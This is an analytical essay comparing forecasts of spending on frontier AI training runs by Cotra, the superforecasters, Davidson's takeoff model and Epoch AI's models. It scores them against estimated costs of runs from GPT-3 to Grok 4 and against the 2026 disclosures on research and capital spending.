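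The spending question matched Cotra's estimate better, though it was about a date one year earlier. It also covered unreleased models, but some participants may have overlooked this, since one of their arguments for a low forecast was that the most expensive experiments might not be public. If the superforecasters were thinking only of published runs, Cotra's multiplier of two to eight for unreleased models would raise their $35 million to between $70 million and $280 million, the top of which is close to her conservative figure of $300 million. This could explain much of the gap in the starting level, but not why their doubling time was more than three times as long as hers.

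### Where the arguments went wrong

By 2023 the largest run had already cost more than $35 million, the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022. If that is right, the forecast was already too low when the tournament closed. The forecasters could not have looked up the figure, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Later runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which the median forecast does not reach until the 2030s or later.

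The claim that costs were flat was the first of the superforecasters' arguments to prove wrong. It relied on a handful of published models, and the public record lagged behind what developers were doing. After the tournament, Epoch AI estimated that costs were doubling every seven months. At that rate, the cost of a $10 million run in October 2022 would have grown to about $115 million by the end of 2024, more than three times the median forecast.

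AI Impacts was right that OpenAI's trend, a doubling every three or four months, could not last. But growth could slow a great deal from that rate and still be far faster than a doubling every eight years.

The data argument was mistaken because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on its size alone. Computation depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. DeepMind gave Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, and more than four times the text, so the two runs used about the same computation. A real shortage of text could still hold back spending later. One forecaster doubted that such a shortage would last, because developers could turn to video, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise concludes that synthetic data and data other than text should be enough for much larger runs.

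Companies did cut costs, but $35 million was tiny for those with $100 billion in cash. Such a firm could lay off thousands of people and still pay for a training run ten times as large. Cheaper computation did not hold down spending either. Computation had been getting cheaper the whole time training costs were rising, because developers used the savings to train bigger models.

The arguments about modular systems and the length of runs are harder to judge. Developers can spend more on a run of a few months by using more chips at once, and they had plenty of room to do so at 2022 budgets. The failure of the 2024 forecast is weak evidence about whether either constraint matters at $100 billion.

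The superforecasters were too cautious about AI's abilities as well as spending. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, across four measures of AI ability, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while AI experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their caution about AI was not part of a general pessimism about technology. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

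## Models in which spending responds to AI progress

Cotra and the superforecasters disagreed about how fast spending would grow, but both assigned a budget to each year. In Cotra's model, the budget for 2035 is the same whether AI systems are earning nothing by then or trillions of dollars. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought spending should depend on what AI can do, because useful systems earn money and attract investment, which developers spend on computation to train more useful systems. Cotra later agreed.

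Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built this loop into a model of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being able to do some human work to nearly all of it. He measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

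Davidson uses Cotra's affordability equation and, with small changes, her distribution for the training requirement. One change is that he assumes AGI needs ten times as many FLOP as transformative AI. In his central scenario, training AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training the 20% system takes 10³² FLOP. He simulates an economy in which spending, hardware prices and algorithms affect one another, whereas Cotra extrapolates each separately.

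### More chips, or a larger share of them

Davidson splits the budget into three factors:

**spending on the largest run = world output × share of output spent on chips × share of the chips' computation used for that run**

Chip production can grow only as fast as companies can build factories. A developer can increase its share of existing chips much faster, if it has the money and can make the chips work together.

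In the original settings of the model's interactive version, the share of output spent on chips grows by 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest run by about 55%, and world output by 3%. Davidson states that all his growth rates are instantaneous, meaning that growth compounds continuously, which gives combined growth of about 2.2 times a year. Treated as ordinary yearly percentages, the same rates would give 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03, or about 1.9 times a year.

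The higher multiple fits his own forecast better. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he starts from PaLM, which cost about $10 million to train in 2022, and guesses that the largest run of 2030 will cost about $4 billion. That is a 400-fold increase in eight years, or 2.1 times a year. The $4 billion is in line with Cotra's projection for 2030, but at a steady 2.1 times a year, the largest run in 2025 would cost about $95 million, a tenth of what Cotra assumed.

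About 70% of this growth comes from the rising training share, which Davidson caps at 10% of the computation that all the world's chips could perform in a year. A developer would reach the cap by using 30% of those chips for four months, which already seemed somewhat aggressive to Davidson.

In 2022 the cap was a long way off. Drew Lohn of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated for Davidson that the world's chips could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year if one counts only separate graphics processors, and 2 × 10²⁹ with the slower processors in phones and other devices. A tenth of that is 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and PaLM used about 2 × 10²⁴. So a developer could in principle have carried out a run 1,000 to 10,000 times larger without anyone making another chip. (Davidson thought Lohn's figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.)

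With the original settings, growth in physical FLOP falls to about 25% a year after roughly 2029, when the training share stops rising. A 2025 re-run of the model attributed the slowdown to the 10% cap, but the *Takeoff speeds report* describes a pause in the share's growth. Davidson expected the share to rise about 100-fold by 2030, which would leave room for another 10- to 100-fold increase, and he held it steady from then until investors took more notice of AI. The pause fits the rest of the model better, because a developer already at the cap could not respond to new investment by taking a larger share of the chips.

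### Wake-up

Davidson uses "wake-up" to mean the point when investors, governments and armed forces grasp AI's economic and strategic value. In his model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, around 2034 in his central scenario.

Davidson expected investment to jump because companies were spending so little compared with what the technology might be worth. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year, while AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks might add $10 trillion a year to world output. The money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations. He models neither source in detail and instead raises several growth rates once AI passes the 6% threshold.

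Chip spending is not one of them. Its share of world output keeps growing at 19% a year, which together with 3% economic growth means that chip spending doubles about every three years. Davidson assumes that after wake-up the world makes chips about as fast as it can, so he looked for evidence of how fast that might be:

- Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the most advanced chips, had been growing at 14% to 29% a year.
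- Countries in the Second World War mostly expanded their munitions output by 20% to 45% a year. Davidson expected chips to be harder, since their supply chain is more complex and nobody can refit an ordinary factory to make them.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubles in that time, output grows by 14% to 35% a year.

He narrowed each range by judgement and averaged the midpoints to get 22%. He would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%. He describes the estimates in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

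The larger change is in the training share, which starts to rise again. Davidson's documents give different rates. The summary says the share triples every year but gives a growth rate of 72%, which only doubles it when compounded continuously. The full report gives 75% in one place and 110%, which does triple it, in another. The share takes about three years to grow tenfold at the lower rates and about two at the highest. At 75%, total spending on the largest run grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year until the share reaches its cap.

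The training share had grown even faster between 2012 and 2018, at about 150% a year, but Davidson thought the engineering would get harder as developers tried to connect more chips. He did not rule out a much faster increase, in which one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and carries out a run 100 times larger than any before it. Spending more before wake-up makes such a leap less likely because it leaves less room for growth, but it could also make wake-up happen earlier.

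Some of the new money goes into research. Davidson estimates that annual spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year after wake-up, up from 4% or 5% before. In his model, each doubling of all the research money ever spent on hardware gives about five doublings of hardware price-performance, so FLOP per dollar could eventually double every nine months or so. The speed-up is slow because decades of past spending make up most of the total, and the total's growth rate passes 10% only after about eight years. Davidson worried that he had been too cautious, since research budgets might jump at wake-up as well as growing faster afterwards.

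Two caps set the spending ceiling. Chip spending can rise to 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year. Davidson reasoned that about 60% of GDP goes to wages, so an economy in which AI does much of the work might spend a comparable share on chips, and then reduced the figure to allow for other costs. One training run can use at most a tenth of the chips' computation, which limits it to 1% of world output. (A footnote in the full report, apparently left over from an earlier version, uses 30% for the first cap and gets 3%.) Cotra's ceiling, 1% of US GDP, is about 0.25% of world output, so Davidson's allows two more doublings. He defended the higher ceiling by arguing that AI would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time anyone came near it. In most of his simulations, AGI arrives before spending gets that high.

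World output also responds to AI, so if automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. Cotra's ceiling does not respond to AI in this way.

### How much the extra spending matters

As a rough calculation of wake-up's effect, suppose the largest run costs $4 billion in 2030 and grows by 25% a year until wake-up in 2034, when it costs just under $10 billion. If the training share can then rise tenfold, it does so in about three years, while chip spending nearly doubles. The largest run of 2037 then costs about $190 billion, compared with $28 billion to $40 billion on Cotra's path, depending on the doubling time.

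The gap in spending is two to three doublings. Cotra's three factors add up to about 1.2 doublings a year in this period, so the extra spending shortens the timeline by about two years. This agrees with Davidson, who attributes about two years of the difference between his dates and Cotra's to faster growth in the share of world output that a developer spends on one training run. He attributes about six years to AI systems that speed up research and economic growth before AGI arrives. Some of those six years also come from spending, because a larger economy allows more investment.

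Other features of his model make the date later. With a training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, his full model predicts AGI in 2044, while Cotra's predicts transformative AI in 2050. Over the whole distribution of requirements, his median date is 2043 and hers is 2053. The comparison understates the effect of his changes because AGI as he defines it is harder to achieve than transformative AI.

In the 2025 re-run, raising the growth rate of chip spending by itself after wake-up, from 19% to 40% a year, sped up takeoff by only about four months. Everything else in the model is changing very fast by that stage. In Davidson's simulations, one year before AI can automate all tasks, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 0.2 years and hardware price-performance about every 0.3 years. By comparison, increasing chip spending by 40% a year instead of 19% adds less than one doubling over three years.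 Davidson also ranked the seven inputs that matter most for the speed of takeoff. The training requirement came first, and the growth of chip spending was not among the seven.

However, the test covers only what happens after wake-up. Faster growth before then means AI can do 6% of tasks sooner, so the whole process starts earlier.

### Fixed growth rates and chosen investment

Epoch AI, which programmed Davidson's model and built its interactive version, has used two different spending rules in its own models. In the Direct Approach model, spending grows 34% to 91% a year regardless of what AI systems earn, which means it doubles every 2.4 years at the slowest and every 13 months at the fastest. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time is slightly slower than this range. In Davidson's model, spending grows faster than the range for most of the 2020s, slower during the pause after 2030, and faster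 again after wake-up.

*GATE* (2025) links AI and the economy in an integrated assessment model, a type of model best known from climate economics. Epoch AI describes the model's core as a feedback loop in which investment buys computation for training and running AI systems, the systems take over tasks from people, and the resulting growth in output provides more to invest.

Davidson's model contains a similar loop, but he had to choose how fast investors would respond. GATE treats investment as the solution to an optimisation problem, in which the returns from automation compete with other uses of the same resources. Investors in GATE take future returns into account from the start, so the model has no wake-up. They still can't invest everything at once, because GATE imposes adjustment costs on computation and other capital to represent the difficulty of expanding production quickly.

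| Model | What determines spending on the largest run | Growth and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The year | $1 billion in 2025, then about 32% a year, slowing toward 1% of US GDP |
| Davidson, before wake-up | Trends in chip spending and the training share | $10 million in 2022, roughly doubling every year to $4 billion in 2030, then about 25% a year |
| Davidson, after wake-up | The training share, chip production and the effect of AI on GDP | About 2.6 times a year until the training share reaches 10%, then about 25% a year or more, up to 1% of world output |
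| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | The year | 34% to 91% a year |
| *GATE* | The best use of resources, given the returns from automation | No preset growth rate; adjustment costs slow rapid expansion |

A spending path that solves an optimisation problem is closer to the rational-firm calculation Cotra would have preferred. It shows how much would be worth spending under the model's assumptions about AI, which may differ greatly from how much real companies can raise. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to derive general facts about the effects of automation and warns that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable. Some odd results may occur only because the software has failed to find the best path, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

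### Would investors respond this way?

Davidson called his assumptions about investment before and after wake-up "hacky". He doesn't model the incentives of the firms that pay for training runs, and he acknowledged that they might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for runs much above $5 billion, even after many people had recognised AI's potential. If so, his simulated takeoff would lose much of the increase in the training share that follows wake-up.

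GATE partly addresses this objection by making investment depend on returns, but its investors may be too confident about those returns. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes an optional setting in which investors are unsure how much automation is achievable and therefore invest less. Another setting assumes, pessimistically, that workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks. With these and a third optional setting switched on, GATE still produces explosive growth around the point of full automation, and world output grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Doubts about returns therefore weaken the feedback between AI progress and investment in GATE but don't stop it. This gives the mechanism some support, though a simulation can't show how nervous real lenders would be.

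Another problem is that Davidson assumes companies put AI to work as soon as it can do a task. If they take years to adopt it, both the revenue and the investment it would have funded arrive later. He replies that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, where they matter most for AI progress, because neither deals directly with the public and both face fewer regulations. This defends the research part of the loop better than the spending part, because a developer that hopes to fund its next training run from sales needs ordinary businesses to buy its products.

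Davidson's spending figures are also hard to compare with real budgets because, after wake-up, they are stated in dollars but measure the number of chips. He ignores the likelihood that buyers will bid up chip prices. If demand doubled the price of a chip, a developer would pay twice as much for the same run, but spending in Davidson's sense would not change. A developer could therefore spend far more than his path implies without getting more computation.

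The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite criticism of GATE, that it leaves out ways progress could be faster. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review based on about three hours with the technical report, he thought GATE was better than earlier models at representing how automation earns money and how that money pays for new chip factories. His main complaint was that its assumptions in effect ignore superhuman performance. AI systems that think much faster or better than people might build factories far more quickly or bypass the existing chip supply chain. GATE's 95th percentile scenario was much less aggressive than what Greenblatt considered the median case.

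He was unsure whether he had understood every assumption, or whether different settings could have met his objections. Epoch AI's optional settings don't meet them, since they all make the dynamics less aggressive. The disagreement is mostly about the period when AI is close to automating everything. A model could be badly wrong about superhuman factory builders and still describe spending reasonably well in the years before, when people build the factories.

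Greenblatt's other objection also applies to those earlier years. As far as he could tell, GATE does not separate the compute developers use for research experiments from the compute they use to train and run models, although he believed research took the largest share. Later estimates from Epoch AI support his view that research takes more compute than training. Epoch estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively.

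## What developers spent from 2020 to 2026

The most expensive training run with a public cost estimate produced Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run cost about $490 million, roughly half of what Cotra expected for the largest run of 2025 and more than the superforecasters expected for 2050. Developers rarely disclose what they spend on a run, so this figure and most like it are outsiders' estimates, usually by Epoch AI. Outsiders know more about total research spending, and most about capital spending, which public companies have to report.

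### How outsiders price a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out the method behind most of these estimates in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* They use the developer's disclosures or credible press reports to find out which chips it used, how many, and for how long. They multiply the number of chips by the hours of use to get chip-hours, then multiply the chip-hours by the hourly depreciation of a chip's purchase price. They add 23% for the cluster's networking, and then the cost of electricity, to get the amortised cost of the final training run.

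They applied this method to 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it was released. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, costs double every nine and a half months, with a range of seven months to a year. Cotra's assumption for the years to 2025, a doubling every six months, is faster than that whole range. But the trend describes the ten largest models of each period, and the cost of the most expensive run may not follow it closely.

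Cottier and colleagues also tried a simpler method, multiplying the chip-hours by the cloud rental price of the chips. It gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, but its cost estimates were about twice as high on average. They think it overestimates costs for developers that own their hardware. Both methods are difficult to apply to Google because it trains on chips it designs itself. The amortised method relies on an estimate of what those chips cost to make.

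These accounting choices explain some of the apparent error in the forecasters' early figures. Cotra put AlphaStar's final run at roughly $1 million, and Epoch AI now puts it at $100,000. Epoch's method gives $2 million for GPT-3, compared with the $4.6 million that one tournament team cited, and $3 million for PaLM, compared with Davidson's $10 million. The forecasters therefore started from costs two to ten times higher than Epoch's.

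### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

The table lists some of the most expensive runs in Epoch AI's data by model release date. Epoch AI converts the costs to 2023 dollars using the US consumer price index, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024).

| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | $4 million |
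| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | $4 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |

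From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost rose 250-fold in a little over five years, nearly tripling each year on average. The growth was very uneven. After OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, the record stayed at $4 million for about three years. GPT-4 then raised it tenfold, and after two years of little change, Grok 4 raised it tenfold again. The tournament team that thought costs had stalled in 2022 was right about the published models, but that plateau was ending.

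The estimate for Grok 4 starts from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days. Epoch AI got a cost of $490 million both by pricing those hours at a rental rate of around $2 each and by adding depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both methods use the same chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't show that the chip-hour estimate is right. Epoch AI inferred that estimate from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and from assumptions about how much larger the training run was than Grok 3's.

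GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is missing from the table. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for around $400 million of that. However, Epoch AI inferred from GPT-4.5's test scores that its training took only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $65 million at the price xAI paid for Grok 4's computation. Estimates made from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, much less than the roughly sixfold gap here. The $400 million figure is probably closer, since test scores are a very indirect measure of computation, but both figures are rough.

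No published estimate has exceeded Grok 4's since. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database, and as of July 2026 the record was still roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Epoch AI also still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in its 2026 summary of key findings. If costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. (Cottier and colleagues had projected that it would happen by 2027.)

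A year without a new record in Epoch AI's table of training costs is weak evidence that spending on the largest runs has stopped growing, because a more expensive run may have gone unnoticed outside the company that did it. The table has no OpenAI model later than GPT-4, no Google model later than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and no Claude model at all. It can only rank models whose developers have revealed enough for an estimate, and xAI has been more open about its hardware than most. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, faster than the older trend.

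### Scoring the forecasts

Cotra worked in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 18% between 2020 and 2023, so GPT-4's $40 million becomes $34 million and Llama 3.1's $50 million becomes $42 million. Grok 4's cost becomes $390–425 million, depending on whether the original estimate is in 2025 or 2023 dollars, and $400 million is close enough for this comparison. The other forecasters used dollars from slightly different years, which changes the comparison by a few per cent.

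| Forecast | Date | Amount | Highest estimated cost by then | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, "quite likely" | End of 2020 | At least $20 million | $3.4 million (OpenAI Five) | 6 times too high |
| Cotra, "quite likely" | End of 2021 | At least $80 million | $3.4 million (OpenAI Five, Megatron-Turing NLG) | 24 times too high |
| Superforecasters | End of 2024 | $35 million | $330 million (GPT-4.5) | 9 times too low |
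| Davidson | 2025 | $95 million | $400 million (Grok 4) | 4 times too low |
| Cotra, conservative | 2025 | $300 million | $400 million (Grok 4) | 1.3 times too low |
| Cotra, best guess | 2025 | $1 billion | $400 million (Grok 4) | 2.5 times too high |

Cotra's first two checkpoints look worst, although they were partly about unannounced models. Her multiplier of two to eight for unreleased runs raises $3.4 million to between $7 million and $27 million, so some company could just about have met the 2020 checkpoint. The 2021 checkpoint is much harder to defend. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and cost $34 million, or perhaps twice that at rental prices, so a secret $80 million run eight months earlier would have had to be larger than anything OpenAI was doing.

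Her projected spending then came much closer to published costs. Between October 2021 and July 2025, the highest published cost rose from $4 million to $500 million, doubling every six and a half months, which is nearly the pace she assumed. This period makes her assumption look somewhat better because it starts at the end of a plateau and ends on a jump. Still, her growth assumption did better over those four years than her assumption about where spending stood in 2020 and 2021. By 2025 her best guess was too high by about one and a quarter doublings, so the critics who thought $1 billion was too much were right. Her conservative figure of $300 million was the best forecast in the table.

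The accuracy of the superforecasters' $35 million forecast for 2024 depends on whether unreleased models count. Llama 3.1, the most expensive model released by the end of that year, cost $42 million, which was within their range of $10 million to $70 million. But the tournament's question also covered unreleased models, and OpenAI paid for GPT-4.5's training run in 2024. That run cost more than four times the top of the range. The superforecasters' longer-term forecasts were less accurate. Grok 4 cost more than twice what they expected for the largest run of 2030, and it passed their 2050 median 25 years early. Only the high end of their 2050 range, about $1 billion, still exceeds every published cost estimate.

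Davidson's spending path, which roughly doubles each year from PaLM's cost in 2022, was about two years behind the record cost by 2025. The growth rate in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, 34% to 91% a year, was also too low. The record cost grew by at least 140% a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Of the forecasters who set out a spending path before 2024, only Cotra expected growth as fast as what followed.

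### The same forecasts in FLOP

In her spreadsheet, Cotra assumes that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount doubles every two and a half years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. At that rate, her $1 billion training run would have used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In 2025, developers reached the amount of training computation Cotra had projected. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, and 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. xAI spent less than half of what Cotra had budgeted, but each dollar bought about three times as many FLOP as she had assumed, so xAI obtained slightly more computation than she had projected.

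The match is less exact than it appears. Dividing Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by its 246 million chip-hours gives a rate equal to 57% of an H100's theoretical maximum for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which is high. Cotra assumed that training runs achieve about a third of the maximum, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for a closely related chip with slower memory and connections. xAI might have used lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster, or the FLOP estimate might be too high relative to the chip-hour estimate. If the chips achieved one third of their maximum, the same hours would yield 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's forecast of computation would then have been about 40% too high, still a smaller error than the one in dollars.

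A similar division works for growth rates. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying spending growth of 3.5-fold a year by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured total. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little over three quarters of the growth in physical computation, and better performance per dollar accounts for the rest. The spending share includes longer training runs, because using the same chips for more hours costs more.

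### Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

At the end of 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took considerably less. These figures include reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to do things like write code and solve science problems. Kaplan and another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, both said that outsiders usually overestimate the figures.

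At the price of Grok 4's computation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million. Denain and Wu assume that other companies' chips run at about a quarter of their maximum rate and rent for $2 an hour each, which would put the cost at about $225 million. Reinforcement learning would cost more per FLOP because it leaves the chips idle more of the time. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore probably cost no more than a few hundred million dollars each, and some far less.

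The disclosure describes only most models and leaves out the largest ones, which a forecaster of willingness to spend would want to know about. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training computation on the forum LessWrong, pointed out this omission in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Still, he lowered several of his own estimates. He halved his guess for the hardware used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. For Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company had postponed to January 2027, he now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from 6 × 10²⁷. A run of that size would cost $1.5 billion at Grok 4's price per FLOP, or something like $800 million if chips keep improving at 49% a year.

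The overestimates come partly from the method outsiders use. When a developer reveals nothing about its hardware, Epoch AI fits a curve relating computation to test scores for models whose computation is known, then reads the unknown model's computation off the curve. A developer with better algorithms gets a higher score from the same computation, so the estimate is too high. Epoch AI recognised this problem with Gemini 2.0 Pro and declined to estimate its computation from test scores. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, the method would overestimate Claude's computation even when it works for other companies' models.

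The older estimates for Claude were better because Anthropic had given hints. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI used a comment like this to place Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, released a few months later, Epoch AI could only guess how far Anthropic had scaled up. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labeled the estimate "speculative". That guess could be right, since Kaplan's statement covers only models released in 2026.

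One reason developers did not simply buy bigger runs is that they could get a better model by adding reinforcement learning to a weaker one. OpenAI spent heavily on a large first stage of training for GPT-4.5, and before reinforcement learning GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than OpenAI's o3, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. After that first stage, o3 was barely ahead of GPT-4o, a model from the previous year. But o3, released about two months after GPT-4.5, scores 149 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, while GPT-4.5 scores 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were likewise almost identical after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

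According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argues that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on how fast it develops AI. Computation would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. If he is right, the cost of the largest run could stop rising while the rest of the compute budget keeps growing. Cotra's model would not capture this, because it uses the cost of one run to measure the whole industry's effort.

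### What the rest of the research budget bought

Denain and Wu cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. A $1 billion run would have taken one fifth of the $5 billion, so OpenAI could have matched Cotra's forecast a year early but chose to spend the money on other research.

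One estimate for one company in one year could easily have been a fluke, but more data became available in January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose their spending on research computation. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs by dividing the FLOP for each model by a chip's realistic speed and multiplying the resulting hours by a rental price. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different speeds and prices.

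Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's research computation, the highest share of the three companies. This estimate depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the cost of the experiments that led to Hailuo.

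Cotra expected a project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run once training runs became expensive. Research computation cost 10.4 times as much as final training runs at OpenAI, 8.1 times at Z.ai and 4.4 times at MiniMax. At first sight, this puts the industry within her range or at its edge.

The comparison makes her range look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. First, the denominators include every final run in the period, whereas Cotra compares a project's cost with that of its single final run. Counting only GPT-4.5, at $400 million, raises OpenAI's ratio to 12.5. Second, the numerators leave out staff pay. Cottier and colleagues found that researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. If pay were a third of OpenAI's research costs, the ratio would be close to 19. By Cotra's reasoning,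 OpenAI should also have the lowest ratio of the three companies, because its runs are the largest.

Companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying what worked elsewhere, which could explain MiniMax's lower ratio. If so, the leading company's ratio would stay high however expensive its runs become, because it has nobody to copy. Three companies are too few to settle this. At a ratio near 20, Cotra's $100 billion run in 2040 would be part of a $2 trillion project, several times more than she thought a company could raise.

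Budgets have grown very quickly since 2024. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computation and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they exceed research spending, and neither company has published separate figures for the two in 2026.

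By these figures, a Claude model at the 10²⁶ FLOP mark, costing $100 million to $225 million, would take 1% to 2% of what Anthropic spent on computation in that quarter. A lack of financing does not seem to be keeping the runs small. Campbell Hutcheson's August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computation. Cotra based her figure for 2040 on how much a company could raise, but Anthropic's figures suggest that this amount may not be a good predictor of what the company spends on its next model.

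### Capital spending and the 1% line

By one measure, spending has already passed Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, which is about $300 billion in current prices. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of about $380 billion in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, or more than 2% of GDP. That share is over twice the Apollo programme's yearly average at its peak.

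The growth in spending would have surprised both Davidson and the superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Each dollar bought about 49% more performance every year, so spending on chips must have grown by roughly 70% a year. Davidson assumed 22% a year once investors had grasped the value of AI, and would have been surprised by anything above 40%.

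No training run has cost anywhere near 1% of GDP. Grok 4 cost about 0.16% of that amount, and capital spending in 2026 could pay for it 1,400 times over. Some of that spending doesn't buy AI computation, because it also covers data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios. Several companies share the rest, and much of their equipment serves other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computation. Those developers divide their share between serving customers, running experiments and final training runs.

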